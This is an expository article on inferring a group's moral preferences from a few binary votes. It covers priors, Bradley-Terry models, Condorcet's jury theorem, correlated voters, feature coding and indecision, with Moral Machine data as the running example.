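# Priors and inductive bias when inferring collective moral preferences from a few binary votes

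## Binary votes, preference models and priors

Researchers often study a group's moral preferences by asking its members a few either-or questions and combining the answers. Each answer is a binary vote, in which a person picks one of two options or agrees or disagrees with a statement. The methods for combining these votes come mainly from statistics, machine learning and social choice theory, which studies the rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

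A claim about the group's preferences always goes beyond the votes, because it also covers members who did not vote, questions that nobody asked, and strengths of feeling that a yes or a no cannot express. The analyst fills these gaps with assumptions made before the count. Many of these assumptions stop mattering when thousands of people answer the same question, but they can determine the result when only three people answer. Two analysts with the same three votes can report 57% support and 100% support without either making an arithmetic mistake.

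### The Moral Machine

A very large collection of such votes comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors to judge accidents involving a self-driving car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills one group, and if it swerves, it kills another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

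One session consists of 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas address each of six dimensions (gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and the number of characters), and the remaining one is entirely random. In those twelve, the software also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The software can generate about 26 million different dilemmas.

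Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, but only a few from each visitor. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used a snapshot of 1,303,778 voters and 18,254,285 votes, an average of 14 votes each. They described each option by 23 features, most of them counts of the different characters, so they had to estimate 23 weights per person from about 14 binary answers. They acknowledge that this may be too few to model an individual accurately.

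Even the total number of votes is too small to cover every possible dilemma. Two dilemmas in every 13 concern the number of characters, so that dimension received about 6 million votes, but the software can generate about 21 million distinct dilemmas of that kind. More than two thirds of them therefore received no votes, and any conclusion about them has to come from votes on other dilemmas.

The visitors were also self-selected. Most of those who filled in an optional survey were male, college-educated and in their 20s or 30s. When Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of the effects held, apart from the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. But people who choose to play an online game about car crashes may differ from the rest of the population in ways this reweighting doesn't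 correct for, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

### From a vote to a preference

One of the published dilemmas sets three elderly pedestrians, who are crossing against the signal, against three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Staying on course kills the pedestrians. A visitor who chooses to stay on course may want to spare the young, protect passengers, hold people responsible for crossing illegally, or avoid intervening. The vote is consistent with any of these motives, and also with an accidental click.

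To get from votes to preferences an analyst therefore needs a response model, an assumed link between what people prefer and how they vote, including how often they err. A standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey its uses, which run from sports ratings to the reward models that score the outputs of AI systems. Every option has a score. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

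P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.33), or 75%. Scores of 5.1 and 4 also give 75%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. An option's strength is the exponential of its score, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For example, an option with strength 3 beats an option with strength 1 in 3 / (3 + 1) of votes.

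The example is close to a measured value. Awad and colleagues found that the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the younger group than for the older one. One of the two groups always survives, so the probabilities are roughly 75% and 25%, which means that being younger adds about 1.1 points to a group's score on the Bradley-Terry scale. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same curve to Moral Machine votes and scored each outcome as a weighted sum of features such as "old" or "doctor".

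The Bradley-Terry model can estimate preferences across many pairs from only a few votes. Twenty options form 190 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability, unrelated to the rest. Bradley-Terry replaces these 190 probabilities with 19 free numbers (20 scores, less one because only differences count). A vote for A over B and a vote for B over C then both affect the estimate for A against C, a pair nobody has voted on. However, Fang and colleagues point out that the model cannot represent a cycle in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the group has such preferences, the fitted scores will not show them.

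### Three votes out of three

The simplest case needs no scores. An analyst picks three people at random from a large group and asks them one yes-or-no question. All three say yes. The analyst wants to know p, the share of the whole group that would say yes.

If a share p of people would vote yes, the chance of three yeses in a row is p × p × p. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes the observed votes most probable, which here is 100%. Few people would trust that estimate, because three yeses would occur 51% of the time even if the true share were 80%.

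Before seeing the votes, the analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed votes at each value of p, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for yes-or-no questions because the posterior is also a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b (unrelated to the scores above), and its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). After y yeses and n noes, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + y, b + n) posterior, with mean (a + y) / (a + b + y + n).

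The two parameters thus act exactly like added votes. With three real yes votes, Beta(1, 1) gives the same estimate as adding one invented yes and one invented no and then taking the plain percentage, which is 4 yeses out of 5 votes, or 80%. Beta(10, 10) adds ten invented votes on each side, so the three real ones raise the estimate only from 50% to 57%, or 13 out of 23. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) gives the usual names of the two weaker priors in the table, Jeffreys for Beta(1/2, 1/2) and Bayes-Laplace for Beta(1, 1).

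| Prior | Phantom votes (yes + no) | Estimate after 3 of 3 | Estimate after 300 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | none | 100% | 100% |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | ½ + ½ | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 + 1 | 80% | 99.7% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 10 + 10 | 57% | 96.9% |

The last column shows that the prior has less influence when there are more votes. Under Beta(10, 10), three real votes make up 13% of the combined real and prior votes, while 300 make up 94%, so a disagreement of 43 points shrinks to about 3. But more votes weaken only the prior on p. If all 300 voters came through a website that mostly attracts young men, 96.9% is an estimate for people like them, and another 300 votes from the same website will not change that.

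The right number of phantom votes depends on what the analyst already knows. Beta(10, 10) puts about 95% of its probability on shares between 29% and 71%, which is sensible for someone who has seen the public split about evenly on many similar questions. It would be a poor choice for whether a car should spare a person or a cat, because most people could have predicted in 2016 that sparing humans would be among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

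The posterior also contains information that its mean leaves out. After three yes votes out of three, the chance that most of the group would say no is 6% under a Beta(1, 1) prior and 26% under a Beta(10, 10) prior. For someone about to act on "the majority view", this difference may matter more than the difference between the posterior means, 80% and 57%.

### Why no method starts from nothing

A flat prior gives every value equal weight, but only on the scale the analyst chose, so it does not avoid taking sides. Beta(1, 1) is flat in the share p and puts half of its probability on shares between 25% and 75%. A Bradley-Terry model works with score differences instead, and for two options the score difference equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A prior that is flat over differences from −5 to 5 puts only 22% of its probability on shares between 25% and 75%, and the other 78% on more lopsided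 majorities.

Removing the limits at −5 and 5 gives Beta(0, 0), which Whelan lists as the Haldane prior. It leans further toward near-unanimity than any prior in the table, even though it has no phantom votes and statisticians have associated it with "total ignorance".

Leaving the prior out does not help either because, as Whelan notes, the maximum likelihood scores sit at the peak of the posterior under a prior that is flat in the logarithm of strength. Counting three yeses from three voters gives an estimate of 100%, which implies that a fourth voter is certain to say yes. In a Bradley-Terry model, that estimate requires an infinite gap between the two scores, a breakdown that becomes common when comparisons are sparse. The estimate also depends on how the posterior is summarized. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior after three yeses has its mean at 80% and its peak at 100%.

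Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias in machine learning as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the examples. As Riddle (1998) writes in lecture notes, a learner that makes no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. In the Moral Machine, a vote on one dilemma is therefore evidence about the millions of dilemmas without votes only if we assume that they resemble it in some respect.

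Inductive bias is the modern term for all assumptions of this kind, including those not expressed as probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model's exclusion of cycles is one example, and recording a pedestrian as "elderly" whether she is 66 or 91 is another. A prior is the part of the inductive bias expressed as a probability distribution over possible preferences.

Regularization penalises estimates that stray from a default, and it usually has the same effect as a prior. Suppose an analyst maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty of 9 × (−ln p − ln(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. Three yeses out of three then give an estimate of 12/21, or 57%, which is the peak of the posterior under a Beta(10, 10) prior. The penalty pulls the estimate just as strongly as the prior does, though the analyst may never have thought of it as a belief about voters. The penalty alone does not supply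 the rest of the posterior, such as the 26% chance that a majority favours no.

Three hundred real votes nearly eliminate the influence of a prior equivalent to twenty phantom votes, but no number of votes will let the Bradley-Terry model represent a cycle. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. The influence of a prior on an identifiable quantity fades as votes accumulate, while the other assumptions continue to affect the result.

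### Where the assumptions enter

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the path from votes to a decision into four steps: collect pairwise comparisons, learn a model of each voter, merge those models into one, and apply a voting rule to the case at hand. Every step relies on assumptions, and before collecting any votes, an analyst also has to decide what they will be evidence of and which group's views they will represent. A vote on the Moral Machine might reflect a considered moral judgment, a first reaction, or a view about what manufacturers should program, and the group might be the site's visitors or a country's whole population.

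The description of the cases comes next, and it determines what we can infer from a vote on one dilemma about another. The choice of questions follows, and is easy to overlook. The main results of Awad and colleagues come from dilemmas that set unlike groups against each other, such as younger against older or fit against large. They expected that mixing in dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, at equal weight, would halve the measured effects of five character attributes. Without any change in people's morals, the effect of age would drop from 0.49 to about 0.25.

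The scores come after that, along with the prior or penalty that keeps them near a default and the assumed similarity between people. Analysts need this assumption because 14 votes are too few to learn much about one person without using other people's votes. They usually do this with a hierarchical model, in which each person's preferences come from a shared group distribution.

The last choice is the rule for combining the individual estimates. Suppose two voters score A one point above B and a third scores B five points above A. A majority vote picks A, while averaging the scores picks B.

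## Deciding what the votes are evidence of

Suppose 20 people vote on whether a self-driving car should spare the younger of two groups, and 12 say yes. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two ways to understand such votes. The first, which we can call the correct-answer reading, is that one option really is better, whatever anyone prefers, and each vote is a fallible report of which one it is. The second, the opinion reading, is that there is no correct answer, only the voters' own preferences, and the purpose of voting is to find a good compromise. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, call the two tasks collective estimation and collective compromise.

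If the votes are evidence of the correct answer, the prior is the probability, before anyone votes, that yes is right, so setting it is a moral judgment. If they are evidence of people's opinions, the prior is a forecast of how many people will say yes, like the Beta priors above, and the analyst can check it against earlier surveys. Someone can think the odds are 4 to 1 that yes is wrong and still expect 70% of people to say yes.

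The two readings also lead to different conclusions. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 randomly chosen people say yes. If the votes are evidence of opinion, they show a narrow majority in favor, with nearly half the group opposed. If they are evidence of a correct answer, and the voters err independently and are right more often than not, then yes is almost certainly correct and the 4,800 who said no are almost certainly mistaken.

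### The jury calculation

The correct-answer reading goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who asked in 1785 how probable it is that a majority decision is true. According to *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989), he meant true by some ideal standard that ranks the options from best to worst. In his model, voters choose independently between two options, and each has the same probability, above one half, of picking the better one. By his jury theorem, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 100 voters is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet used the model to argue for wider participation in decisions (*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, 2020).

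The theorem gives the chance of a correct majority before the vote. An analyst who already has the votes needs the reverse, the chance that yes is right given the count. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives it from Bayes's theorem. If voters are right with probability p, and m is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, then

posterior odds = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))^m

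With p = 0.6, each yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is right by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and each no vote divides them by 1.5, so a yes and a no cancel out. Suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 against yes, or 0.25. Three net yes votes raise them to 0.84, which still favours no. A fourth raises them to 1.27, or a 56% chance of yes.

The assumed accuracy of voters matters at least as much as the prior. Overturning the same 4:1 prior takes two net votes if voters are right 75% of the time, and 35 if they are right 51% of the time. With accuracy held at 60%, raising the prior odds from 4:1 to 1,000:1 increases the requirement only from four net votes to 18.

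List also relaxes the assumption that voters are equally accurate whichever answer is right. Suppose people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, so that 80% say yes when yes is right and 40% say yes when it is wrong. Each yes vote then doubles the odds that yes is right, and each no vote divides them by three. Twelve yeses and eight noes multiply the odds by 2^12 / 3^8, or about 0.62, so this majority for yes is evidence that the right answer is no.

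### Margins and supermajorities

The formula depends on the votes only through the margin. List compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote and finds the second more reliable, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. A margin of four votes overturns a 4 to 1 prior, whether the vote is 12–8 among 20 voters or 52–48 among 100. As turnout rises, the share of yes votes needed to overcome the prior falls toward one half.

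A 60% supermajority rule also requires 12 votes out of 20, but it requires 60 out of 100, a margin of 20. At an accuracy of 0.6, that margin would overturn a prior of about 3,300 to 1 against the proposal. Anyone who justifies the rule as caution about a doubtful proposal must therefore consider the proposal far more doubtful when 100 people vote than when 20 do.

However, the formula assumes that the analyst knows how accurate the voters are, and nobody has measured how often people are right about morality. If 1,000 independent voters were each right 60% of the time, they would split roughly 600 to 400 in one direction or the other. A split of 502 to 498 is more than six standard deviations from either, so the analyst should then doubt the 60% figure. If the analyst instead starts by treating every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely, a close result suggests that the voters are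 barely better than chance, and each vote counts for less.

| Voters | Yes votes needed to overturn 4 to 1, accuracy 60% | Yes votes needed to overturn 4 to 1, accuracy unknown | Yes votes needed under a 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 502 | 514 | 600 |

The prior still fades when the accuracy is unknown, but more slowly. With even prior odds and unknown accuracy, a 12–8 vote makes it 81% likely that yes is right, and a 52–48 vote makes it 65% likely. An analyst on the opinion reading who starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior gets exactly the same figures for the chance that most of the group would say yes, so analysts cannot tell from the arithmetic which of the two claims the votes support.

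In a second paper, *What is special about the proportion?*, List (2003) looks for conditions under which the proportion alone would determine how reliable a decision is. Voters' accuracy would have to fall along a particular curve as their number grows. In one version, it falls from 70% with 12 voters to 52.5% with 100. The jury theorem then fails, because accuracy falls too fast for the extra voters to make up for it.

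The usual defence of supermajorities belongs to the opinion reading. A 60% rule gives a veto to any minority larger than 40%, and the share needed for a veto should not shrink as turnout rises. List accepts this as a good reason for a fixed proportion, especially where there may be no independent fact to discover. A supermajority rule and a prior can therefore both require 12 votes out of 20 for unrelated reasons.

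### When voters copy one another

Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for every net vote is valid only if voters err independently. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) mentions deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons they might not. Suppose that 100 voters belong to 20 groups of five, and everyone in a group copies the same member. A 60–40 result for yes then amounts to 12 independent votes against 8. If the prior odds were 4 to 1 against yes, the posterior odds should be 1.27 to 1 in favour, but an analyst who overlooks the copying will report about 830 to 1.

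A common correction converts correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of language models. The paper implies that N votes with a correlation of ρ between each pair count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 1/9, 100 votes count as 8.3 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise that number above 9.

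But the correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) translates a standard model of voters copying an opinion leader into covariances and correlations. Suppose that each of 100 voters copies the leader a third of the time and otherwise votes independently, and that everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two votes is then 1/9, and the correction predicts that the majority is right about 72% of the time, but the true figure is 61%. On average, 73% of voters are right when the leader is right and 40% when the leader is wrong, so the majority nearly always follows the leader. Adding voters would bring the majority's accuracy closer to the leader's 60%.

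*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski with the general point that the same pairwise correlations are compatible with very different majority accuracies. Dependence can also make a majority more accurate. Ladha showed in 1992 that this happens when voters tend to make different mistakes, since one person's error then offsets another's.

### Voting rules as estimators

When there are more than two options, treating votes as evidence of a correct answer can also supply the voting rule, which is to choose the maximum likelihood estimate of that answer. Condorcet solved the cases of two and three options. Two centuries later, Young solved the general case and arrived at a rule Kemeny had already proposed, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences.

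Conitzer and Sandholm started with familiar voting rules and asked which are maximum likelihood estimates under some response model where voters err independently and with the same error probabilities. Every rule that awards points by position on the ballot qualifies, including plurality, which gives one point for first place and none for the rest. In the response model for such a rule, the probability that a voter ranks the best option in a given position is proportional to 2 raised to the points for that position. Multiplying these probabilities across voters adds the points in the exponent, so the option with the most points is the maximum likelihood estimate of the best option.

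The single transferable vote, used to pick a winner, is not a maximum likelihood estimate under any model of independent votes. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Suppose six voters rank the options b, a, c, four rank them a, b, c, and three rank them c, a, b. Option c is eliminated, its three ballots go to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. If another 13 people vote the same way but with b and c swapped, a wins again. But if all 26 vote together, a has eight first places against nine each for b and c, so a is eliminated first. This can't happen with a maximum likelihood estimate from independent votes, because if two sets of votes each make a the most probable answer, so do the two sets together.

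A rule that passes this test may still be a compromise. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximises some measure of the voters' total utility if and only if it is the maximum likelihood estimate for some response model. A plurality winner can therefore be interpreted as either the best guess at the right answer or the option that serves the voters best. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that without the independence requirement, every voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimate for some response model, so having such a model is not in itself a reason to prefer a rule.

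### Inferring an ideal preference

One proposal from the field of AI alignment extends the correct-answer reading to entire systems of values. It addresses the question of what a very capable AI system should aim for when it acts on behalf of many people. It assumes that there is an ideal preference over outcomes, U*, and treats people's votes, V, as data about it:

P(U* | V) ∝ P(V | U*) × P(U*)

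The first factor on the right is the response model. With simple independent errors, the most probable answer is roughly the majority's choice, but a richer model could allow for several clusters of voters with different values. The second factor is the prior, where a designer can include symmetry conditions and make any ideal preference that violates certain rights extremely improbable. The designer can instead impose the rights as constraints, which rule such preferences out. A separate decision rule then turns the posterior into an action, for example by choosing the most probable option.

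A prior is much weaker than a constraint, because a narrow majority can overturn even a strong prior. Suppose the designer sets odds of a million to one against any ideal preference that tells a car to spare people of higher social status. If voters err independently and are right 60% of the time, a margin of 35 votes for such a preference overturns those odds, so 518 to 482 among 1,000 voters would be enough. A constraint would hold whatever the vote, even if nearly everyone had found a good reason to revise the right.

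Much of the trouble comes from assuming that voters' errors are independent. People want rights partly as protection against prejudices that many voters share, and the response model doesn't account for shared prejudice. Suppose the designer allows a 1% chance that prejudice would produce the observed result even if the right is valid. The votes can then multiply the odds against the right by at most 100, so prior odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor stay at 10 to 1 or better at any turnout. The designer can therefore protect the right without treating it as certain.

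None of this works if the votes are treated as evidence of people's opinions, because the prior is then a forecast of what people will say. Lowering the probability of an answer because it would be unjust only makes the forecast less accurate. Rights have to be applied later, as limits on what the group may do with the result.

### Who chooses the prior

An obvious objection to a prior with moral content is that it gives the designer votes. If voters are right 60% of the time, prior odds of 4 to 1 count as much as 3.4 votes, and odds of a million to one count as much as 34. The designer could defend the prior by pointing to earlier referendums or a constitution the group has adopted. If the prior rests only on the designer's own convictions, the objection seems right.

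But leaving the prior out doesn't answer the objection. Condorcet's formula contains no prior, and List observes that Condorcet implicitly assumed a prior of one half. That prior is also a moral position, and few people would accept it for a choice between a person and a cat.

If the prior is explicit, others can change it and repeat the calculation. With voters who are right 60% of the time, the 12–8 vote makes yes 84% likely to be right if the prior odds are even, 56% if they are 4 to 1 against and 34% if they are 10 to 1 against. Publishing all three results would show readers that the vote has not settled the matter, but it would not give the designer authority to pick one. Letting the group vote on the prior doesn't solve this, because that vote needs its own decision rule. For a binding decision, a supermajority rule has the practical advantage that people can agree on it without agreeing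 on the probability that a moral claim is true.

Voting weights raise a similar problem. On the correct-answer reading, a voter who is right 90% of the time deserves as much weight as 5.4 voters who are right 60% of the time. Someone would then have to decide who the moral experts are. Pitis and Zhang find unequal weights natural in academic peer review but worry about their fairness in national elections. On the opinion reading, equal weights are the natural starting point, whether the analyst counts votes or averages fitted preferences.

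### Whether ideal advisers would agree

The proposal also works only if there is a single ideal preference to infer. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks whether people idealized in this way would have to agree, and what would follow if they did not.

The philosopher Michael Smith argues that they would. On his view, a rational desire is one whose justification other people could also recognise, so two fully informed advisers who still disagreed could not both be rational. Adler replies that this is a demanding definition of "rational". On an older view, which he traces to Hume, rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. An impartial adviser could then favour equality over total welfare because equality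 fits her deepest values, while another adviser with the same information favours total welfare. Adler concludes that one can reasonably accept or reject Smith's view.

If the advisers can disagree, their preferences must still determine the moral facts by some rule. Adler proposes that every adviser counts equally, that an option all of them prefer is better, that an option none of them ranks lower is at least as good, and that the comparison of two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two. The resulting ranking may leave options incomparable but may not contain cycles. With three or more options, and advisers who might hold any combination of rankings, only one rule meets these conditions, and it ranks one option at least as high as another only if every adviser does. Two advisers with opposite preferences are therefore enough to make two options incomparable. Adler acknowledges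 that some will think this rule makes too many options incomparable, and that they might avoid this by dropping the condition that a comparison depends only on how the advisers rank the two options.

With only two options, majority rule also meets the conditions, so a single yes-or-no question could have an answer even if the advisers were divided. The difficulty arises when an analyst combines binary votes on many pairs into one ranking. If the ideal ranking has gaps, a model that considers only complete rankings will still assign a probability to A being better than B when neither is, and more votes could push that probability toward 0 or 1 without making it more meaningful.

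## Describing the moral cases and modelling the answers

Most of the cases will never receive a vote, whether the analyst wants the correct answer or a summary of opinion. To infer preferences about these cases from votes on others, the analyst describes every case with a short list of features and assumes that people's preferences depend only on those features.

### Features and additive scores

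For the Moral Machine, Kim and colleagues started with 24 counts per outcome, covering the characters and facts such as crossing on a red light. They converted these counts into 18 more abstract features. For example, a girl counts as young and female, and two old men add two to the count for "old". The score of an outcome is the weighted sum of these features.

A vote between a girl and an old man now affects the prediction for a boy and an old woman, because the same weights apply to both pairs. This helps when votes are scarce. Kim and colleagues fitted their models to eight votes from each of up to 128 people and predicted each person's next five. Models with weights on abstract features predicted better than models with weights on the characters themselves. Their full model, which also estimates how members of a group resemble one another, predicted better still.

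Additivity is a strong assumption. It implies that adding the same bystander to both groups can't change anyone's preference, because the bystander's weight cancels out. It also implies that five cats count exactly five times as much as one, so if a child is worth 1.4 points and a cat 0.3, the car should kill the child to save five cats. No set of weights fits a person who would rather save more cats than fewer but would never sacrifice a child to save any number of them.

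### One vote and three codings

Suppose an analyst has a single vote, which saves a girl of 10 over a man of 70, and fits a Bradley-Terry model with weights for age and sex. The vote doesn't show which of the two mattered. To get an estimate anyway, the analyst maximises the log-likelihood minus half the sum of the squared weights. This is the same as finding the peak of the posterior when each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the maximum,

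weight of a feature = (1 − P) × (girl's value − old man's value)

where P is the fitted probability of the observed vote. The weights are therefore proportional to the differences between the girl and the old man, and these depend on how the analyst wrote the features down.

If the analyst codes "young" and "female" as 0 or 1, the girl's value is 1 higher than the old man's on each feature, and both weights are 0.34. When the choice is between a boy and an old woman, the two weights cancel, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being spared. If the analyst records age in decades instead, the girl and the old man differ by 6 on age and by 1 on sex. Each decade of age lowers the score by 0.42, while being female raises it by 0.07, so the model gives the boy a 92% chance of being spared over the old woman.

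| Features in the list | Girl over old man | Boy over old woman |
|---|---|---|
| Young (0 or 1), female (0 or 1) | 66% | 50% |
| Young, child, female (each 0 or 1) | 71% | 57% |
| Age in decades, female (0 or 1) | 93% | 92% |

Nobody asked the voter about a boy and an old woman, so the differences in the last column come only from the coding. By giving the same prior to a weight per decade and a weight for sex, the analyst assumes that a 60-year age gap typically matters six times as much as a difference in sex. A common precaution is to divide each feature by its standard deviation across the cases, but then the answer depends on which cases the questionnaire includes. The middle row shows that listing a feature twice under different names has a similar effect to changing its scale.

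This influence disappears quickly if someone asks the missing question. Suppose the same voter saves an old woman over a boy. The first and last codings in the table then give exactly the same weights, zero on age and 0.67 on being female. But if further votes give age a weight other than zero, the two codings will treat a person of 30 and a person of 40 differently. Coding age in decades makes the gap between them count as much as the gap between 60 and 70, while a 0-or-1 coding that classes both people as adults ignores it. More votes can change the weight on age, but not how each coding spaces the ages.

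### Interactions that an additive model misses

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for failures of additivity in 15.2 million Moral Machine votes between two groups of pedestrians. Their additive model had 22 weights: one for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network of more than 3,000 parameters, which could represent complicated interactions between characters. With small samples, the network predicted votes on new dilemmas less accurately than the additive model. It became more accurate only with much more data, when it predicted 76.8% of votes correctly, compared with 75.6% for the additive model.

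The average margin is small, but the errors on particular dilemmas are large. In one dilemma, a person is crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal is crossing legally in the other lane. The additive model sums the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving, and the total exceeds the difference in value between the person and the animal. The model therefore predicted that 70% of voters would kill the person, but only 30% of 2,541 voters did.

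Agrawal and colleagues found such cases by checking where the additive model disagreed most with the network. Comparing the model with the raw votes worked less well. In the dilemma where the model and the votes differed most, 99% of 649 voters had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% of voters chose to kill the people. After the researchers added features for the patterns they found, such as a general preference for humans over animals, their interpretable model predicted as accurately as the network.

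An additive model can represent an interaction if the analyst lists it as a feature. But a naive list of three-way interactions in the Moral Machine has more than 11,000 entries, and 14 votes per person are too few to estimate that many weights. An analyst with few votes has to decide in advance which interactions to include, perhaps using someone else's larger dataset.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested their findings in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. One experiment tested whether adding a bystander to both sides leaves people's choices unchanged. Participants chose between a child and an old adult, and then between the same two people with another adult beside each. When the child's side was crossing illegally, the extra adults reduced support for that side in three of four comparisons, perhaps because people excuse children for breaking the law but not the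 adults with them. When nobody was at fault or the child's side was crossing legally, seven of eight comparisons showed no significant difference. In another experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs, so the preference for humans over animals was weaker when the humans were criminals.

Even when preferences are additive, an analyst may not be able to recover the weights from the votes. For example, if every question sets a girl against an old man, no number of votes will separate the effect of age from that of sex. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that an analyst with error-free votes can efficiently learn to predict votes on new pairs from the same source. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The paper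 also proves that it can be impossible to recover the weights efficiently unless the analyst chooses the questions. The weights of a model that predicts well can therefore be a poor basis for claims such as "age matters twice as much as sex".

### Preferences about the whole rule

Every model described so far scores one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who have preferences about a whole decision rule, which fixes what to do in every case. They prove that score-based models such as Bradley-Terry are a special case of their own model that requires two assumptions. The first, which they call separability, is that people can judge each case without knowing what the rule does in the others. The second is that people can always decide.

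Concern for equality violates separability. In one of their examples, a good arrives on each of two equally likely occasions, and each time the rule gives it to person A or person B. An egalitarian wants each of them to receive one. She would vote to give the first good to A if B is getting the second, and to B if A is. If she treats these two possibilities alike, they cancel out, and her egalitarianism doesn't affect her vote.

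Suppose equality makes up 90% of her concern and a wish to favour her relative, A, makes up the other 10%. Only the 10% affects her votes, so she favours A both times. A score-based model can fit these votes perfectly and recommend giving A everything. By her own weights, that rule is worth 0.10, while giving one good to each person is worth 0.95. More votes would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of this kind cannot identify the weight of a preference that cancels out.

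Other preferences of this kind do affect the votes, but a score-based model represents them incorrectly. Someone who wants A to receive 55% of the goods and B 45% will lean towards A each time, and the model again assigns everything to A. Likewise, a person who spares the younger group in one Moral Machine dilemma may object to a rule under which the old die every time.

The exact cancellation depends on how people imagine the rest of the rule. A real voter may have a specific background in mind, such as a health service that already neglects the old, and vote to correct for it. Her vote then carries information about equality, but the analyst doesn't know what background she assumed. If her assumption changes between questions, her answers will look inconsistent. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret the comparisons,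 but leave the formal details to later work.

### When people cannot decide

A forced choice also hides whether the voter found the question easy, trivial or agonising. Flanigan and Si keep separate totals of the evidence a person sees for each option. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as when the choice is between her mother and 1,000 strangers. Conflict within one person resembles the incomparable options in Adler's account of disagreeing advisers.

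Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the totals. Suppose a person's evidence totals 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B on one question, and 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B on another. With the noise level that Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person chooses A on each question. With the thresholds they use in one set of simulations, the person is in conflict on the first question and indifferent on the second.

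McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, and another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The first group cast 83% of its votes for the more popular patient. The second group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient, 74 for the other, and 275 for the coin flip.

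An analyst might discard the coin flips, which gives the more popular patient 89%, or split each one evenly between the two patients, which gives 77%. Neither figure matches the result when people are forced to choose, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both interpretations statistically. They also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most prefer a coin flip when they have the option. An analyst who saw only the forced votes would infer a strong preference, even though most people saw little reason to discriminate.

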